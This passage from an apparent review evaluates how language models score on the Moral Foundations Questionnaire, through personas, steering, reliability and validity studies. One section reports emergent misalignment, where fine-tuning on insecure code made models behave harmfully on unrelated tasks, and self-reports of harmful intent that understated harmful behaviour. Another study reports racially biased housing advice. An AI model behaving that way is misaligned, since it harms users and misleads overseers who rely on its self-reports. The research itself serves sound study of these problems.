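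Andersen and Dichas stress that the persona contained no scores or example answers, but it did include a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Since all three models had scored well above the Norwegian average on at least one foundation, the word "moderate" could have brought their scores closer to that average even if the models knew nothing about Norway. Giving the same persona another nationality would help separate the effect of the word from that of knowledge about Norway.

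The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the check based on the catch items from about 30% to about 98% when the researchers reversed the numbering of the answer scale. Part of the change in this model's scores may therefore come from more accurate reading of the scale, so a study of personas should include the catch items in every condition.

Andersen and Dichas also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal state directly. They ran two contrasting sentences through the model, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and took the average internal state at layer 15 for each. The difference between the averages gives a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$, which they added to the state $\mathbf{h}$ at the same layer while the model answered the questionnaire:

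$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction. With $\alpha = 5$, Gemma 4's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but authority and purity rose more, by 8.4 and 5.9. Setting $\alpha = -5$ should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1.0.

Steering towards betrayal cut Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 1.87 because it made the scores more even. The steering had failed, and this side effect would have looked like success if judged by distance alone. The two Qwen models did worse, giving nearly the same score for every foundation. Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences per vector, one layer and one strength, which they chose using a model that failed the catch items. Their result is evidence against this simple setup but doesn't show that activation steering fails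 in general.

### Emphasizing one foundation

Researchers can also prompt a model with a moral priority instead of a political or national identity. Abdulhai and colleagues tried several sentences per foundation on DaVinci2 and kept the one that raised that foundation's score most relative to the others. Some of the selected sentences are odd. The one for purity was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which has nothing to do with purity but worked better than "You believe in purity". The team found no prompt that raised fairness without raising care.

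The researchers then used the winning prompts in a conversation in which a charity worker asks the model to donate to Save the Children. If the model agreed, it could choose $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. They ran each prompt 20 times and calculated the average donation from the probabilities of the five amounts.

| Prompt | Average donation | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | $144.87 | ± 6.35 |
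| Purity | $112.45 | ± 14.91 |
| Fairness | $108.07 | ± 17.15 |
| Authority | $97.71 | ± 35.91 |
| Liberal | $95.86 | ± 7.61 |
| None | $92.66 | ± 15.17 |
| Care | $88.09 | ± 34.64 |
| Moderate | $79.36 | ± 10.43 |
| Conservative | $23.93 | ± 50.81 |

The average donation under the conservative prompt is low mainly because the model often refused to donate. Abdulhai and colleagues report refusals in 7 out of 10 runs. If refusals were counted as zero, the model gave about $80 on average when it did donate, almost the same as under the moderate prompt.

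Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that differences in MFQ scores correspond to differences in behaviour. The experiment shows that the prompts changed both scores and donations, but not that the scores predict donations, because each prompt could have affected the two separately. For example, the loyalty prompt was "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", and a model told that it is willing to make sacrifices may give more money regardless of its loyalty score.

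The scores also don't easily explain the donations. The care prompt led to slightly smaller donations than no prompt, although the charity helps children in need. Conservatives stress loyalty and authority, yet the loyalty and authority prompts led to larger donations than no prompt, while the conservative prompt led to by far the smallest. A better test would run all the candidate prompts, including the rejected ones, through the donation task and check whether prompts with similar scores lead to similar donations.

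In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but measured the effect on a political test. They told each of 12 models that its moral views matched a set of questionnaire answers, which either endorsed or rejected the MFQ items for one foundation. The models then took the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to score people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The table gives the average difference in score between endorsing and rejecting each foundation. A positive number means the models scored further right or more authoritarian when told they endorsed it.

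| Foundation | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 |

The effects go in the directions that moral foundations theory predicts, but their sizes are harder to interpret because they come from comparing two extremes that few people resemble. Hardly anyone rejects every statement about care, for example, so raising a model's care score by a realistic amount could have a much smaller effect.

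Some MFQ items are themselves political. One fairness item is the claim that it's morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money, so telling a model that it agrees already gives it a left-wing economic opinion. But this overlap can't fully explain the economic shift, which was still −6.5 when Yuan and colleagues told the models that they strongly endorse or reject fairness, without showing them any items.

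The shifts were mostly larger when the models answered for someone else. For authority, the models moved by 9.3 points on the social axis when asked to pick the option most likely to appeal to a voter with the given moral views, compared with 6.8 when the prompt presented the views as their own. Results from asking a model to play a person are therefore not interchangeable with results from asking it to predict that person's choices.

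### Robustness and susceptibility

Models' training data contains a great deal about liberals and conservatives. Costa and colleagues instead used 100 personas that were more ordinary, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, and measured each model's robustness and susceptibility. Robustness is how consistently a model answers when it plays the same persona repeatedly, and susceptibility is how much its answers differ between personas.

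Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the mean of a model's ten answers to item $q$ as persona $p$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. Robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{100 \times 30}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

For susceptibility, the researcher calculates the standard deviation of the 100 persona means on each item and averages it over the 30 items. With $\bar{\mu}_q$ as the mean over all personas,

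$$\tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar{\mu}_q)^2}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\tau_q$$

Robustness is easier to understand when converted back into rating points. The table does this for eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Robustness | Average spread of repeated answers | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
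| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 3.31 | 0.302 | 0.77 |

If a model answers an item ten times and one answer is a point away from the other nine, the standard deviation is 0.32. Grok 4's average standard deviation is roughly what it would be if this happened on almost every item for every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5's is what it would be if this happened for about one in 34 combinations of item and persona. The difference is real, but it is about a third of a rating point, and "33 times more robust" makes it sound larger. Even for Grok 4, changing the persona affected the answers much more than repeating the question did.

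Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. It does not measure accuracy, because a model could get a high score by playing each character well or by relying on stereotypes.

Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training, while susceptibility depends mainly on pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They base this on the finding that the company behind a model explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, while model size has no clear effect. For susceptibility, the company explains 54%, which is not statistically significant.

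The clustering by company is strong, but companies differ in pre-training data and model design as well as post-training, and they may apply the temperature setting differently. Some models reason before they answer, which can lead to different ratings even if the final digit is chosen with almost no randomness.

The case for pre-training is even weaker. With 15 models from six companies, company would explain about 36% of the variance by chance alone, so the observed 54% is unremarkable. But a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. If all the companies used similar post-training, that could also make susceptibility similar across models. To settle the question, researchers could train copies of one model differently and repeat the measurements.

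### Fine-tuning that causes broad misbehaviour

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure computer code and, as a control, fine-tuned copies on secure code. They then gave every version the same 100 personas and 30 questionnaire items.

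Training models on insecure code raised their susceptibility by 70% on average and cut their robustness by 75%. Further training can therefore change both measures, which counts against a simple division between pre-training and post-training. This result doesn't show what causes the differences between commercial models, since companies don't normally train them on insecure code.

Fine-tuning on secure code also cut robustness by 60%, so much of the loss did not come from harmful content. The size of the variation differed more, with answers to most inconsistent items varying by a single point after training on secure code and many varying by two or more after training on insecure code. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and item after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

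The answers also became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. This helps to explain the rise in susceptibility, because two personas that used to answer 2 and 3 may now answer 0 and 5. A higher susceptibility score can therefore reflect cruder role-play rather than a better ability to distinguish personas.

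Costa and Vicente think that training on insecure code damages a model's ability to represent different characters, which they call persona-model collapse. Another theory is that the model adopts a villainous character, but there is some evidence that this isn't the only explanation. When the original models played toxic characters, their care and fairness scores fell. Most of the models trained on insecure code scored high on all the foundations, including care and fairness, when they weren't given a persona.

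A high care score is therefore no sign that a model is safe. It may reflect a tendency to rate everything highly rather than concern for others. Costa and Vicente could not use the catch items to check for this because they included only the 30 scored items. They did show that GPT-4o could still follow instructions, as all its versions correctly looked up numbers in a table 300 times out of 300.

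They also examined the layers of one of the Qwen models, using 1,000 personas. After training on insecure code, the differences between personas in the final layer were spread over 10.5% fewer effective dimensions than before. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only about half a percentage point. There was one training run for each type of code, so this is modest support for the theory.

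The effect on susceptibility was also much smaller with other harmful data. Training two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice raised susceptibility by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error. The training settings were also gentler, so the type of data may not explain the smaller effect.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied whether such models describe themselves accurately. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to realign them with correct answers or secure code. Their tests included the MFQ-2, and they rescaled the scores to show how far each model had moved from the original. The rescaled scores suit before-and-after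 comparisons but can't be compared with human averages.

Their other tests show a risk of relying on what a model reports about itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for harmful behaviour and 0.92 for harmful intentions, which the researchers measured by asking the models what they would prefer to do. After the repair, the score for stated intentions fell to 0.09, but the score for harmful behaviour fell only to 0.43.

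## Testing whether the scores are reliable and predict behaviour

The MFQ has known weaknesses as a test of people, so some of the problems that researchers find with models may come from the questionnaire itself. Psychologists usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, the coefficient behind the 0.70 rule of thumb. For a scale of $k$ items, the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

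Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the respondents' answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the answers rise and fall together across respondents, $\sigma_T^2$ is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1.

*The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of online donations, lists MFQ-30 alphas of 0.69 for care, 0.65 for fairness, 0.71 for loyalty, 0.74 for authority and 0.84 for purity. If the six fairness items vary equally, an alpha of 0.65 means that the average correlation between them is only about 0.24. Shorter forms do worse, partly because alpha falls as items are removed. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, every alpha for a 20-item version was below 0.53. The MFQ-2 does better. In *The immorality of too much money*,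 a study of 20 countries, its alphas ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 in Argentina and from 0.68 to 0.88 in Belgium.

The MFQ-30 also probably does not measure five separate things. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) used data from 11,496 people and found that none of the existing models of the questionnaire fitted well. Their model keeps care and fairness but divides the three binding foundations into five: loyalty to clan, loyalty to country, hierarchy, purity and sanctity. It adds broader individualizing and binding factors, and a general factor for the tendency to agree with everything. This gives some support for comparing individualizing with binding scores, but less for interpreting a loyalty score by itself, because someone can be loyal to family and indifferent to country.

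The five factors have been especially hard to reproduce outside Western countries, though at least one team succeeded. The Dutch study also lists the related criticism that populations respond in different patterns, so the same score may not mean the same thing in two countries. Any study that measures a model's distance from several national averages has the same problem.

### Unrelated text, new wording and reversed scales

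Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether unrelated text would change a model's scores. They took 50 random dialogues from a collection of books, put each one before the questionnaire and scored DaVinci2 and PaLM again. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores varied little, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less overall. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the models' moral tendencies were fairly consistent across contexts.

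The experiment makes it less likely that the scores were due to one particular prompt. But a model that answered 3 to every question would also get consistent scores, and the researchers changed only the text before the questionnaire, not the questions or the answer scale.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ and tests of sexism and racism to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They reworded each item without changing its meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". The table shows the percentage of MFQ answers that stayed the same.

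| Change | Lowest model | Average of 17 models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 61% | 88% | 97% |
| Rewording | 41% | 63% | 85% |
| Reversed options | 40% | 58% | 72% |

The models' inconsistency under rewording is less bad than it looks, because people also change some answers when the wording changes. Jung and colleagues gave both wordings to 144 people, and on the MFQ every model's consistency fell within the human range, though that range was generous because it excluded only statistical outliers. They had no human comparison for reversed options, but expected nearly all answers to stay the same because earlier studies had found that the order of options has little effect on people.

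The measure is strict, counting a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 0 to 5. It also doesn't measure how the foundation scores change. If two of the six loyalty answers change by one point each, the loyalty score stays the same when they move in opposite directions but rises by a third of a point when both go up. Anyone repeating the test should also report the change in each foundation score.

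The models ran at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% of its answers after the punctuation change and 62% after the reversal, so most of its inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97% after the punctuation change but only 47% after the reversal, which suggests the order affected its answers. A study that uses only one order can't separate this effect from the model's values, so running both orders and averaging the results is worthwhile.

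### When the meaning changes but the words hardly do

A reliable model should keep its answer when only the wording changes, but change it when the meaning does. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the second requirement in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. They altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the scenario described a different act. In the study, 374 people rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

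| Original act → altered act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running in it to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

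On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.89 for GPT-3.5. Llama 3.1 70B (0.80) and Centaur (0.83), a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, did not differ significantly from people on this measure after correction for multiple tests, but their ratings changed differently from people's.

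Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond more to a text's surface resemblance to their training data than to its meaning. If so, models whose answers closely match people's on a published test may partly be reproducing memorized material. The MFQ has been online since 2008, and Abdulhai and colleagues themselves suggested that GPT-3 might have seen completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

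The experiment doesn't show that models memorized the MFQ, since it used none of the questionnaire's items. The altered scenarios were also strange (one involves an elderly mosquito), and a model might treat "shave" as a typing error for "shame", even though the instructions said that odd wording was intentional. Newer models that reason before answering might do better. A similar test of the MFQ would be easy to run, for example by changing "I am proud of my country's history" to "I am ashamed of my country's history". A model that agreed with both would be responding to the topic or agreeing regardless of what the statement said.

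### Other tests and actual advice

Jung and colleagues next tested convergent validity, meaning whether MFQ scores correlate with other tests as theory predicts. In people, higher authority scores tend to go with more benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection, and higher fairness scores with less hostile sexism. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation was 0.43 for the first pair and −0.37 for the second, both in the expected direction.

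This is modest evidence. With 17 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and several of the models are closely related. The tests also overlap in content. One of the MFQ's authority items is the claim that men and women each have different roles to play in society, so a model that agrees with it is likely to agree with some of the benevolent sexism items too.

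The more important test was whether the scores match behaviour in realistic tasks (ecological validity). Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, of which 60 concerned authority, 44 purity, 43 fairness, 43 loyalty and 37 care. The care, fairness and loyalty dilemmas came from an existing dataset. For authority and purity, the team searched Reddit advice forums for posts that resembled MFQ items, had GPT-4o rewrite the posts as short dilemmas and checked the results by hand.

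Each dilemma came with a possible action that the researchers marked as supporting or opposing the foundation. In one dilemma, a boss has deliberately not told some employees about an event, and keeping the secret counts as supporting authority. GPT-4o judged whether a model's advice favoured the action. The model's score was the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported the foundation.

The correlation between models' MFQ scores and their advice was weak or negative for all five foundations. If the scores predicted advice, models with higher authority scores, for example, would side with authority more often. The comparison covers 16 models and excludes Centaur, which did not follow the instructions well enough.

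This finding is tentative, partly because GPT-4o's judgements differed from human labels in 12 of the 100 answers that the researchers checked. Some of the dilemmas are also debatable measures of their foundation. In one, a family dog has bitten a child, and advice to spare the dog counts against care, even though the MFQ's own care items include the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do.

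The models also gave very similar advice, a limitation that Jung and colleagues don't discuss. The share of advice that supported authority ranged only from 0.23 to 0.34, a difference of about seven of the 60 dilemmas. GPT-4o disagreed with human labels 12% of the time, which would also amount to about seven dilemmas, so errors that favoured one model's writing style could change the ranking. With 16 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

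If models with different authority scores give almost the same advice, the scores are of little use for choosing which model to ask for advice.

The results for racism are harder to attribute to a lack of variation. The researchers asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving to a city, then compared the recommendations on an index of income, rent, employment and similar measures. The neighbourhoods suggested to white people scored between 0.01 and 3.21 higher, depending on the model. Models that scored as less racist on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in this task. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about race or sex trigger the caution that developers train into models, while an ordinary request for housing advice does not. The MFQ's more sensitive items could trigger the same caution.

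It would also be unfair to demand a close match between scores and behaviour from models when people don't show one. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* used the MFQ in two of its three studies of people, and as its title indicates, general values only weakly predict what people do in everyday life. With models, researchers have less need for a questionnaire as a substitute for observing behaviour, because they can observe it directly, cheaply and thousands of times.

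### One respondent or a population?

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues compared the abstract values of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with their concrete judgements. They gave each model the MFQ-30 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in the same conversation. They ran 200 conversations per model, half with the MFQ first, and treated each as a separate participant. After discarding invalid replies, they had 189 conversations for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude.

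The table gives the average alpha on each test and the share of the variation in vignette ratings that MFQ scores explained ($R^2$).

| Respondents | Alpha, MFQ | Alpha, vignettes | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

People's MFQ score for each foundation predicted how harshly they judged violations of it. For GPT-4, this was true only of loyalty. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for every foundation, which looks more like a general tendency to give high ratings than a concern for purity. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models were reasonably consistent within each test but not between them, and called this hypocrisy. Jung and colleagues later gave nearly the opposite summary of the study, saying it found reasonable validity but low reliability.

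However, low correlations across repeated runs don't establish hypocrisy. Suppose one person who always values fairness and condemns cheating takes both tests 100 times. Their answers will vary slightly with mood and attention, but there is no reason for a slightly higher fairness score to coincide with slightly harsher ratings of cheating. The correlation could be close to zero even though the person's views are coherent. The correlation across different people, by contrast, reflects lasting differences in what they value.

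Nunes and colleagues showed that the models did not carry small differences over from one test to the other, even though both were in the same conversation. A better test of coherence would be to give both questionnaires to many models and check whether those that score higher on loyalty also judge disloyal acts more harshly. Models tended to give the binding foundations less weight in both Costa and colleagues' questionnaire study and Kirgis's vignette study, which hints at broad agreement between the two tests, but the studies used different sets of models.

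Alpha and factor analysis are difficult to apply to a language model because both describe differences between respondents. If a model gives identical answers in every run, alpha is undefined because every variance in its formula is zero. At a higher temperature alpha can be calculated, but it describes random variation in one model's output. Researchers can create more variety by giving a model many personas, but the result depends on the personas they chose. They can also treat different models as the respondents, but there are few of them and many share a developer or training data.

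Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual and left out alpha and factor analysis. They say nobody has established what would count as individual differences among language models, citing Sühr, Dorner and colleagues' *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025). In an earlier study of personality tests, Sühr and colleagues did run factor analyses on models' answers. According to Jung and colleagues, the factors were arbitrary and did not match those found in people.

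Low variance makes the problem worse, because a few unusual runs can then determine a correlation. Later work cites *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) for finding that models' answers vary little and lack the pattern of relationships with other measures that theory predicts. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed something similar in models trained with reinforcement learning, which answered the MFQ so confidently that their answers were distributed quite differently from people's.

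This objection applies to statistics that need a sample of respondents. A researcher can still describe one model's answers and check whether they change when the wording does. But a good alpha in a human sample doesn't show that a model's score is reliable.

### Evidence from inside the models

One reply is that models distinguish the moral foundations internally, despite the problems with their questionnaire answers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven open models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They expanded the vignettes to about 200 scenarios per foundation and used these to calculate a direction for each foundation in the model's internal states, much as Andersen and Dichas calculated their steering vectors.

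The team then checked these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts better than chance. In the weakest cases, a relevant post scored higher than a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions therefore existed before post-training, which strengthened some and weakened others.

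Yu and colleagues also used these directions to steer the models' answers to the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the target score rose or fell steadily with the strength of the intervention. This is a much better result than Andersen and Dichas got with one pair of sentences per foundation, probably in part because Yu and colleagues had far more scenarios and chose the layer that responded best in each model. Steering also changed answers about political ideology and other values as moral foundations theory predicts.

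These results suggest that the foundations are more than labels researchers impose on a model's output. They are weaker evidence that a model holds the values it reports, because predicting text well requires a model to distinguish a story about betrayal from one about injury, whether or not it is inclined to condemn either. The team also used more questionnaires to measure the effects of steering. Running the steered models on Jung and colleagues' dilemmas would show whether steering also changes the advice they give.

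### Stable and recognizable answers

Another reply is that the answers are too stable and distinctive to be noise. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires, including the MFQ-30, to nine models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model completed them five times in English and five times in Chinese. Most models gave highly consistent answers when they repeated a questionnaire. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified which model produced the fifth 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was as high as 78% when it was trained on one language and tested on the other.

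After up to five attempts per item, 15% of the MFQ items still had no valid answer. The rates were higher for loyalty (27%) and purity (22%), which supports the concern that refusals fall unevenly across the foundations. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model 67% to 78% of the time. Shao and colleagues calculated a score whenever at least one item had an answer, so some scores may rest on very few items.

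The MFQ's scores also changed more than those of the other six questionnaires when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. They collected the two sets of answers in April and June 2026, so updates to the models could account for part of the change.

A stable profile that identifies a model may still not be a valid measure of its morals, just as handwriting can identify people without measuring theirs. Shao and colleagues claim only that the profiles capture reproducible patterns of response, and they say researchers still need to find out when those patterns predict behaviour outside questionnaires.
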